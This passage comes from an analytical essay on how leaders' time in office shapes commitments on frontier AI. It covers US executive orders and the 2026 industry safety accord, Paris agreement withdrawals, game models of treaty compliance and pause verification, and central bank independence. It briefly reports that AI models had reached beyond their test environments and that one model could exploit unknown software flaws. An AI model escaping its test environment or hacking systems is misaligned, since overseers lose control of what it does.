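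The rejection of Amodei's proposal is weaker evidence of short-term thinking than it looks, because a patient government might also refuse a pause that left a rival ahead. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal part in setting standards. To tell short-term thinking from concern about a rival's lead, one would need to see what China's leaders did when slowing down would not leave them behind, for example if the United States had already slowed.

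China's open models offer a more useful test, because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies if a danger appears later. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy. Yet Chinese companies have continued to publish the weights of some of their best models, with official encouragement. Open release also lets outsiders inspect a model and helps Chinese technology spread. But a government mainly concerned with keeping its options open until it understood the risk would probably have limited such releases by now.

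The binding rules, adoption targets and open releases support the second reading, while most of the support for the first comes from speeches and voluntary documents. Both kinds of evidence could change quickly if China passes a general AI law.

Neither reading shows that Xi's long tenure shaped the policy. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), China set up a network of research institutions in 2025 that describes itself as the counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had created over the previous two years. So governments whose leaders face regular elections had moved first. Chinese concern about loss of control became explicit in 2024, six years after the amendment, when AI models were improving rapidly everywhere.

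## A term-limited US president and frontier AI, 2025–2026

Donald Trump began his second term on 20 January 2025 and must leave office on 20 January 2029, because the US constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. He has been a lame duck throughout this term. His predecessor, Joe Biden, could still run again when he issued his main executive order on AI in October 2023, but he ended his campaign in July 2024 and finished his AI policy as a lame duck.

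The research on governors suggests that a term-limited president may neglect harm that will occur after he leaves office, act on his own convictions because he no longer needs votes, or try to help his party's next candidate.

### Biden before and after he stopped running

Biden's 2023 order made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. It also covered privacy, discrimination and lost jobs, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without Congress's approval.

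In October 2024, three months after leaving the race, Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security. He told the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to test frontier models for dangers such as the ability to assist with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A week before he left office, his administration issued a rule that capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy.

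| Biden's measure | Could he still run again? | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Yes | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Yes | It still exists, under its third name |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | No | Trump ordered a review of it in January 2025 |
| Chip-export rule, January 2025 | No | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |

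The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. Its testing agreements with developers also survived. They began with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and now include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements are voluntary and place little burden on developers, which may be why they lasted when the reporting duty and the chip caps did not.

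Companies would have had to start complying with the chip rule in May 2025, four months after Biden left office. A president who cared only about what happened during his term would have had little reason to write it.

### Removing rules in 2025

Trump's party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order. Trump repealed it, and three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under it and asked for a new AI plan.

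According to the government website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the resulting action plan of July 2025 had three parts: faster innovation, more AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump wanted agencies to find and remove regulations that held AI back. But the plan also called for research into understanding and controlling AI models, and for tests of whether frontier models threatened national security. It imposed no new safety duties on developers.

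On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* justifies the order by the cost of complying with rules that vary between states. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a team to challenge these laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify the most burdensome laws, and states that kept them could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a single national standard, and the White House sent Congress a proposed framework in March 2026.

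### The order Trump refused to sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines, but the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him.

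Officials then drafted a milder order, under which developers could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported this, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source as saying that Trump "just hates regulation". Attendance may also have been a factor, as people familiar with the plans told Nextgov/FCW, for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), that several chief executives could not attend.

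Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, all spoke to Trump in the final hours. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for the order to be shelved, according to PYMNTS. Kahn reports that earlier that week Sacks had seemed willing to accept voluntary testing, but that he then told Trump it would work like a licence in practice and a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

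### The June order and the September accord

Trump signed a revised order 12 days later, on 2 June. It asks developers to give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Agencies had 60 days to design a classified test of how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and would use the results to help decide which models the review should cover. The Treasury would run a clearing house to find and repair software flaws.

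According to Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks secured the shorter review and kept it voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. He and another official also pushed for a clause stating that the order did not authorise mandatory licensing.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* compares the signed text with a leaked draft and finds that the main difference was the cut from 90 days to 30. Most major developers already let the government test their models, so the order may have changed little in practice. Ferren and Nguyen are more positive in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Ferren calls the order an important first step, though he doubts that the owners of water plants and school networks will install fixes quickly enough.

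On 29 September Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence, websites and reports. The safety terms were in a separate accord that he signed the same day with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

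- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

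Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking it, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The signers left open the possibility of later legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

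### After the midterms

A White House task force on AI began work in October, with 120 days to advise Trump. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a divided administration. Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. By then the Commerce Department had carried out voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

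Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. WilmerHale counts 256 Democratic seats to 169 Republican in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few undecided. It expects hearings and subpoenas on AI policy from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also expects tougher oversight and possibly a federal standard.

On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

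| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies set no date for the auditors to finish, and the pledges remain voluntary. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice-chairs, thinks audits and reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. Presumably, directors who hid a bad audit from investors could face legal action.

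### Three predictions about a lame duck

The first prediction is that Trump will neglect harm expected after January 2029. Consistent with this, his measures concentrate on existing dangers, such as hacking and unpatched software, and none sets a level of capability at which developers must stop. But a fixed departure date cannot by itself explain why he moved towards oversight in 2026, because a president who ignored everything after January 2029 would have given a loss in 2030 no weight in 2025 or in 2026.

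Trump may instead have come to expect the danger sooner. If in early 2025 he thought models able to attack major computer systems would arrive in 2030, he could leave that problem to his successor. Once Mythos existed, the same short time horizon gave him a reason to act. A lame duck may therefore put off precautions until he expects the danger during his own term.

The same reasoning makes it harder to blame the lack of stronger rules on Trump's departure date. Christiano's estimate puts a substantial part of the danger before Trump leaves office. A president who believed this would have ample reason to act even if he cared about nothing after 2029. Trump more likely doubts the danger, thinks these voluntary measures are enough, or gives more weight to something else.

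The second prediction, that he acts on conviction, has more support. In May he dropped a testing system that polls suggested his own voters wanted. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A president concerned about his legacy can look decades ahead and still prefer speed to caution.

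However, Trump opposed Biden's AI order while he still needed votes in 2024, so becoming a lame duck did not free him to repeal it. Biden pursued government testing of frontier models both before and after he stopped running. Neither man clearly changed direction when he no longer faced re-election. Trump's first term is not a useful comparison because frontier models like today's barely existed then.

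The third prediction, that he serves the next candidate, is harder to test because that candidate needs both votes and money. Signing the order in May would have helped with votes, but refusing could have helped to raise money, since some wealthy technology executives opposed it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that JD Vance, the vice-president and a possible candidate in 2028, praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Some opponents of the May order reportedly tried to get Vance's staff to raise concerns with Trump, but it is unclear whether Vance's prospects influenced the decision.

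Biden's memorandum fits this prediction a little better. He signed it less than two weeks before the election in which his vice-president, Kamala Harris, was the Democratic candidate. But a long document on national security was unlikely to win her many votes, and the chip rule came after she had lost.

Comparing two presidents cannot settle which prediction is right. They belonged to different parties, listened to different advisers and dealt with very different AI models, so even a clear difference between their policies would not show the effect of being barred from re-election.

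### China, lobbying, voters and cyber risk

Trump cited competition with China as his reason for abandoning the May order, and that reason could also have persuaded a president seeking re-election. But his administration also approved sales of advanced AI chips to China, which Democrats are investigating. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Even so, a government whose overriding aim was to preserve its lead would probably have been more reluctant to approve them. Ferren sees an unresolved dispute inside the administration over whether to race ahead, take control of AI for military use or reduce the worst risks first.

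The timing in May makes lobbying a strong explanation for that decision. Officials had negotiated the order for weeks, and Trump dropped it within a day of speaking to Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg. But he already disliked regulation, so they may have only needed to confirm his doubts. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order.

Public opinion, by contrast, favoured regulation. A poll of Republican voters published the day after the cancelled signing found that 79% supported government safety tests before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns on AI risk, but other polls also show support for regulation. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him to test and approve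 powerful models before release.

Voters may have had more influence on the accord, which Trump signed five weeks before the midterms. Zuckerberg said its purpose was to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. The December deadlines may also have been meant to show progress before Democrats began their hearings, although the task force was at work before the election. But voter pressure doesn't necessarily produce precautions against catastrophe. WilmerHale reports that candidates campaigned mainly on lost jobs, electricity bills linked to data centres and children's use of chatbots.

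New evidence of cyber risk best explains why Trump considered more oversight. The May draft came about a month after Mythos, and the accord's promise about hacking followed real incidents. The White House also stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to press reports that Kahn cites. A president who opposed regulation was therefore willing to restrict a particular model, without creating a general rule, when the danger was immediate.

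Sacks's warning about a later administration was one of the few arguments made in May about the period after Trump's term, and he used it to argue against the precaution. Keeping the review voluntary gives only limited protection against what he feared, because the next president can revoke the June order, including its clause on licences, and write a stricter one.

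## The United States, the Paris climate agreement and promises that outlast a leader

US presidents can undo a predecessor's promises to other countries as easily as they can revoke some domestic orders. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama in 2016, left under Trump in 2020, returned under Biden in 2021 and left again under Trump in January 2026. Other governments therefore have reason to ask how long an American promise about AI would last. They also have to judge promises from rulers who may stay in power for decades.

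### Four changes in ten years

Nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris agreement in December 2015. Each sets its own target for cutting emissions and must report on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target.

The US constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and Obama had no prospect of getting that many votes. His officials therefore negotiated an agreement that he could join on his own authority. In the final hours, they got "shall" changed to "should" in a line about rich countries setting economy-wide targets. The administration argued that the remaining duties, which were mostly reporting requirements, rested on existing law and on the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

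| Step | President | Formal notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | Obama | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Left | Trump | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Rejoined | Biden | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Left again | Trump | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

A country must belong to the Paris agreement for three years before it can give notice of withdrawal, and then wait another year to leave. Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but these rules kept the United States in the agreement until the day after the 2020 election. Rejoining under Biden took 30 days, so the country was out for 107 days. The second exit took only one year because the three-year period had already passed by 2025.

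In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris agreement, so if that withdrawal takes effect, a later president would have to rejoin both. Lawyers disagree about whether rejoining would need a new Senate vote.

### How other countries respond to an exit

According to Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, the chair of the group of least developed countries called the first US withdrawal a "betrayal". Other parties to the Paris agreement reaffirmed their commitments, and none left before Biden rejoined. China announced its 2060 carbon-neutrality goal six weeks before the US withdrawal took effect. The agreement survived, though countries may have promised or done less than they would have if the United States had stayed.

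Other members of the Paris agreement could do little through climate policy to punish the United States for leaving. They can't exclude one country from a more stable climate, and raising their own emissions would harm them too. A country that leaves a trade agreement is easier to punish, because its partners can restore their tariffs.

Schmidt used UN records of 2,579 treaties from 1945 to 2010 to look for wider consequences of leaving a treaty. He studied 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a treaty on its own, and compared the remaining members with similar countries outside the treaty. Over seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements to which the leaver already belonged. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. Exits from security and economic agreements also reduced cooperation on other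 subjects, but exits from environmental and human rights agreements did not.

### Punishing a leader instead of a country

Partners may care about who broke the promise. After the Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered support to his son and successor, Abdullah, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed. McGillivray and Smith use this case in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* to argue that partners often punish the individual leader, so a change of leader can restore cooperation.

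In the model, two governments decide in each period whether to keep an agreement. If both keep it, each gets 3 points, and if both break it, each gets 2. A government that breaks it while the other keeps it gets 4, and the other gets 1. If the injured partner never trusts the country again, cheating gains one point now and loses one point in every later period. That future loss deters only governments with a discount factor of at least 1/2.

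Now suppose that the partner refuses to deal only with the leader who cheated. Citizens can restore cooperation by removing that leader, and will do so if it is cheap enough. A leader then keeps the agreement if

δ ≥ g / (g + W)

Here g is the immediate gain from cheating (one point) and W is what a period in office is worth to the leader. If a period in office is worth 10 points, the required discount factor falls from 1/2 to 1/11, so even a very impatient leader keeps the agreement. Citizens might benefit from the cheating and still remove the leader afterwards, because a replacement can start afresh.

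This works only when citizens on both sides can easily replace their leaders. If either leader is hard to remove, the required discount factor returns to 1/2. It would therefore not help sustain an agreement between the United States and China. The model also has no term limits. A president in a final term has no later term to lose, so W is zero and the required discount factor rises to 1. That president could break an agreement and leave a successor to repair the damage.

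Trump's second exit from the Paris agreement fits this prediction, but he announced the first while he could still run again. His opposition to the agreement explains both exits more simply. Biden's easy return is weak evidence that a new leader gets a fresh start, because the agreement lets any member of the climate convention rejoin.

Schmidt's results suggest that partners' distrust can outlast the leader who caused it. Cooperation had fallen by 5.3% one year after an exit and by 9.8% after four years, and members were still joining fewer agreements with the leaver after ten years. Many of the responsible leaders must have left office by then. Schmidt did not test this directly by comparing countries that had since changed leaders with those that had not.

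### Why many democratic promises survive elections

Gaubatz (1996) found that military alliances between democracies lasted longer than those between autocracies or between a democracy and an autocracy, although democracies change leaders often. He argued that democratic values and institutions help governments keep commitments when public preferences change.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied two-country alliances from 1919 to 2001. They found that autocracies were more likely to break an alliance early after a new leader came to power with a different base of support, but democracies were not. According to QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, an entry in a Swedish institute's data catalogue, researchers identify such a change by comparing the social groups that keep the new leader in power with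 those that kept the previous one there, so a new leader with the same backers doesn't count.

Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found a similar pattern in alliances, UN votes and economic sanctions. On trade, however, democracies also changed course when a leader with different supporters took over. Trade divides voters into clear winners and losers, so each side has more reason to demand a change.

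*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) gives two reasons why democracies have steadier foreign policies. First, elected leaders need large coalitions, which tend to overlap. If two successive leaders each need 55% of voters, at least 10% of voters must have supported both, whereas two rulers who each depend on 5% of the population may share no supporters. Second, legislatures, officials and courts can block a leader who wants change. South Africa's government, for example, planned to leave the International Criminal Court until judges ruled that parliament had to agree.

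The same reasoning explains why Trump could leave the Paris agreement more easily than NATO. Congress voted overwhelmingly in support of NATO and later barred presidents from withdrawing from it unilaterally. No such law protected the Paris agreement. Senate approval might not have prevented withdrawal, since presidents have left approved treaties without asking the Senate. But needing that approval would have forced Obama to win over many Republicans at the start, and their party might then have been slower to leave.

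Some researchers already doubt these findings, which may not hold for ever. Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, find that democracies are no more reliable as allies than other states once the analysis accounts for how states develop. Stable, settled countries may be more likely both to become democracies and to keep their alliances. Mattes also worries about voters so divided that each government mainly wants to undo what the last one did, which fairly describes the four US decisions on Paris. In Rice University's *New Rice book*, Leeds suggests that Brexit and Trump's changes in his first term may be exceptions to a century-long pattern, but the second US exit makes it harder to treat Paris as a single exception.

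### What a long-ruling autocrat's promise is worth

An autocrat who expects to stay in power can make a twenty-year promise and still be there to keep it. He can also break it whenever he likes, and his successor may not feel bound by it. The table compares the chance that different promises remain unbroken for 12 years, which covers three US presidential elections. It assumes a 40% chance at each election that the other party takes over, and a 5% chance each year that the autocrat leaves office.

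| Promise | Chance it lasts 12 years |
|---|---|
| A president's, if the other party always reverses it | 22% |
| A president's, if the other party reverses it half the time | 51% |
| An autocrat's, if he never breaks it but every successor does | 54% |
| An autocrat's, if he also has a 5% chance of breaking it each year | 29% |

With these illustrative numbers, long tenure helps much less if the ruler may change his mind, and a democracy gains a lot when both parties support a promise.

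A secure ruler has more reason to keep his word if he values later cooperation. McGillivray and Smith consider a period in which cheating is worth 10 points instead of 4. A leader then keeps the agreement only if his discount factor is at least 0.875. Suppose an autocrat cares about the points only while in office and discounts the future by a further 5% a year. If he has a 5% chance of leaving office each year, his discount factor is about 0.90 and he keeps the agreement. If the chance is 20%, it is 0.76 and he breaks it. If cheating were worth 20 points, he would need a discount factor of about 0.94, so he would cheat in both cases.

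Whether an autocrat's successor keeps the promise may depend on who put the successor in power. Leeds and her colleagues found that the danger to alliances came from new leaders whose supporters differed from their predecessors'. If the Chinese Communist Party replaces Xi with someone who depends on the same groups, a Chinese promise could survive him. A general who seized power with his own supporters would have less reason to honour it. Xi has named no successor, which makes it harder for foreign governments to judge whether the promise would last.

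Some autocrats make their promises more believable by letting outsiders enforce them. Under a bilateral investment treaty, a foreign company can take a government that seizes its property to an international tribunal. Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff, in *Cooperative Autocracies*, argue that these treaties help autocrats more than democratic leaders because investors trust autocrats less. Suppose investors think an autocracy has a 60% chance of seizing their property and a democracy a 10% chance, and that local courts in either country would reverse one seizure in ten. The chance of losing the property for good is then 54% in the autocracy and 9% in the democracy. If a tribunal would reverse seven seizures in ten, those chances fall to 18% and 3%, a drop of 36 percentage points for the autocracy and 6 for the democracy.

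More investment should strengthen the economy and help the leader stay in power. Arias and colleagues tested this on leaders between 1960 and 2013 in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the most autocratic states, signing a first treaty was associated with an 87% lower hazard of losing office. They found no clear effect in states that scored 5 or more on a democracy scale from −10 to 10. Credit ratings and bond prices also improved after autocracies signed.

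An 87% fall would cut a 20% yearly hazard to under 3%, which seems too large an effect for one treaty. Rulers who already feel safe may find it easier to attract partners and sign treaties. The researchers tried to rule this out with further tests, and the difference between autocracies and democracies remained. The effect gives autocrats a selfish reason to accept outside limits when doing so brings in money. However, although a tribunal can order compensation for a seized factory, it can't undo the training of a dangerous AI model.

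### Promises about AI so far

Governments' joint statements on AI have mostly been easier to abandon than the Paris agreement. In November 2023, under Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, the United States refused to sign a declaration that about 60 countries supported. China signed both. Britain, whose government had also changed between the two summits, signed the first but refused to sign the second. The texts differed, so refusing to sign the second did not withdraw support for the first.

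Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement created no legal duty and no procedure for leaving, so either government could drop the promise without telling anyone. This makes it hard to tell whether the promise outlasted Biden's presidency. The regular talks on AI that the White House announced in September 2026 are not evidence that either government has kept the promise on nuclear weapons.

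A better reason to expect that promise to last is that each country has reason to keep it even if it doubts the other. Biden's administration had already adopted human control over the use of nuclear weapons as US policy in 2022, and few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war. A pause in developing frontier AI would be much harder to sustain, because each side would be giving up something it wants.

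On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. This newest declaration falls short of a pause. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Emmanuel Macron, the French president behind the call, must leave office in May 2027, so its future will soon depend on his successor. The companies' promises don't depend on who governs France, but they are voluntary, as are the countries' promises.

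### A pause agreement and verification

A government can accept a pause only if it expects the other side to comply under its next leader as well as its current one. If it expects the other side to resume work in two years, it has a reason to continue in secret now. Inspections can partly make up for a lack of trust.

McGillivray and Smith's game can show how much, with one change. Suppose that a country gets 4 points for every year it cheats without being caught, and 2 points a year for ever after inspectors catch it. If v is the yearly chance of detection, and δ now includes the chance that the leader loses office, cheating doesn't pay when

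v ≥ (1 − δ) / δ

| Leader's weight on next year | Detection chance needed each year |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 11% |
| 0.76 | 32% |
| 0.60 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 100% |
| Below 0.50 | No detection chance is high enough |

The first two rows correspond to the autocrats with 5% and 20% exit hazards, and the less secure ruler needs about three times as much monitoring. A leader who gives next year less than half the weight of this year will cheat even if discovery is certain, because the gain comes before the punishment. Cheating may also be far more tempting than the game assumes. If it gained three extra points a year instead of one, the detection chances needed in the first two rows would rise to about 32% and 95%.

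The game also assumes that the injured side can retaliate later. If a secret project gave one country a decisive military advantage, or produced a model that humans could not control, discovering it a year later would be too late. Inspectors would therefore need to find the project while it was still being prepared. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and so many specialised chips, but inspectors can't tell from the outside whether they are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

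Inspections cannot stop a new leader from openly leaving an agreement. Iran accepted close monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 anyway. Schmidt notes that Iran's president said the US exit had destroyed mutual trust.

An agreement can slow open withdrawal. The Paris rules delayed Trump's first exit for almost his entire term, and an AI pause could likewise bar withdrawal for three years and then require a year's notice. But membership alone would not prevent a country from resuming development. In June 2017 Trump said the United States would immediately stop carrying out the Paris agreement, more than three years before it could legally leave. A notice period would be more useful if inspectors kept their access until the last day, because other countries would then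 have time to see what the departing country was building.

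## Central banks, climate law and other attempts to bind later leaders

Foreign governments that distrust a country's next leader can ask for inspections and long notice periods, but a current leader who distrusts a successor has to rely on domestic law. The leader can write a plan into a statute or hand the decision to an insulated agency, a public body whose heads cannot easily be directed or dismissed by whoever is in office. Both are meant to create a credible commitment, a promise others believe because breaking it would be difficult or would harm whoever broke it. Central banks are the most familiar insulated agencies, and economists developed much of the theory of such commitments while arguing about inflation.

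### Why a good plan may not last

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that time inconsistency can affect a well-meaning government as well as an autocrat tempted to seize investors' mines. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody lived. It announces that it won't pay for flood defences, but people know it will protect houses once they are built. So they build there, and the government pays for levees.

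Their better-known example is inflation. Workers and employers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. A government can therefore gain by promising stable prices and then letting them rise.

Suppose that inflation's harm to society, measured in points, is the square of the inflation rate, so 1% inflation does 1 point of harm, 2% does 4 and 3% does 9. Each percentage point of inflation above what people expected adds 8 points of benefit through extra jobs, and each percentage point below it takes away 8.

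| People expect | Government chooses | Cost of inflation | Effect on jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | −16 | +32 | +16 |
| 4% | 4% | −16 | 0 | −16 |
| 4% | 0% | 0 | −32 | −32 |

Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing 4% inflation. Going from 3% to 4% adds 7 points of cost and 8 of benefit, while going from 4% to 5% would add 9 points of cost for the same 8 of benefit. People can work this out, so they expect 4%. The country ends up in the third row, with inflation and no extra jobs, although the government would have preferred the first row.

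The government in this example isn't short-sighted. Patience helps a government keep its promises only if people remember broken ones. If one surprise makes them expect 4% for ever, the government gains 16 points now and loses 16 in every later year. It therefore keeps its promise if its discount factor is at least 1/2. A prime minister who has an even chance of losing an election this year, and discounts the future by a further 5%, weights next year at only about 0.48, so breaks the promise. If people forgive after two years, the required discount factor rises to about 0.62.

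Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example, a banker who gives inflation twice the weight society does would choose 2%. People would expect 2%, and society would lose 4 points instead of 16. The banker doesn't have to be more patient than the politicians, though a long, secure term gives a banker more reason to protect their reputation.

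Rogoff's ideal central banker cares more about inflation than the public does, but still gives some weight to jobs. A banker who cared only about inflation would hold prices down when oil prices jumped, for example, no matter how many jobs were lost.

### What central banks have achieved

Early evidence for central bank independence looked clear. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Independence had no clear link with growth or unemployment, so low inflation seemed to have no economic downside.

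Sixteen countries is a small sample, and they differed in many other ways. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have punished any government that allowed high inflation, regardless of who set interest rates. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong financial sector, which dislikes inflation, produces both independent central banks and low inflation. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, found that independence explained little once they accounted for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation.

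Formal independence may also mean little in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks*, found that a central bank's legal independence did not predict inflation in developing countries, but the turnover of its governors did. Inflation was higher where governors changed more often or, in the terms used for leaders, where their exit hazard was higher.

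In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, removed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The third, Naci Ağbal, lost his job two days after raising the main rate to 19%. Rates later fell, and annual inflation passed 80% in 2022. World energy prices were also rising, but few other countries had inflation nearly as high.

The best evidence that independence itself matters may come from Britain. On 6 May 1997, five days after an election, the new Labour government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Within weeks, the inflation rate implied by long-term government bond prices fell by roughly half a percentage point. Investors' memories and the strength of the banks had not changed in that time, so investors were probably responding to the Bank's new independence.

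A central bank has a big advantage over an agency that guards against rare disasters, because the public can soon see from monthly inflation figures whether the bank is failing. The public can learn much less about a safety agency from a few years without a disaster.

### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 is a more ambitious attempt to bind later leaders, because it set its main target more than forty years ahead. The House of Commons passed it by 463 votes to three. It originally required greenhouse gas emissions to be 80% below 1990 levels by 2050, and in 2019 Parliament changed the target to net zero.

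A government could easily ignore a target for 2050, so the Act divides the time until then into five-year carbon budgets. Each budget is a legal limit on total emissions, and ministers must set it about twelve years ahead, usually long before they know who will have to meet it. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level. Ministers can choose a different level but must publish their reasons. They must also produce policies to meet the budgets and respond in Parliament to the committee's yearly progress report.

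| Period | Year set | Limit (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 2009 | 3,018 | Met, by about 1% |
| 2013–17 | 2009 | 2,782 | Met, by about 14% |
| 2018–22 | 2009 | 2,544 | Met, by about 15% |
| 2023–27 | 2011 | 1,950 | Period still running |
| 2028–32 | 2016 | 1,725 | Still to come |
| 2033–37 | 2021 | 965 | Still to come |

Britain changed prime minister six times between 2008 and 2024, and no government exceeded a carbon budget or repealed the Climate Change Act. That is a better record than the United States has with the Paris agreement, but it is only partly due to the Act. The financial crisis cut emissions in the first budget period, and the Covid-19 pandemic cut them in the third. Most of the remaining reduction came from replacing coal in power stations, which European rules and a British carbon tax also encouraged. Meeting the later budgets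 depends on changing how people heat their homes and travel, and the Climate Change Committee has repeatedly warned that existing policies fall short.

Ministers face no fine for missing a carbon budget, but campaigners can use the duties to sue. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net-zero strategy did not explain well enough how its policies would meet the budgets. In 2024 the court also found the replacement plan unlawful, because the minister had approved it without proper information about the risk that its policies would fail. The government had to write a third plan, which it published in October 2025. The courts could make ministers plan properly, but left the choice of policies to them.

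In 2023, the Act allowed Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to delay a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035 while keeping the 2050 target. The next government restored the earlier date. Leaving the committee without a permanent chair for about two years from mid-2023 also required no change in the law.

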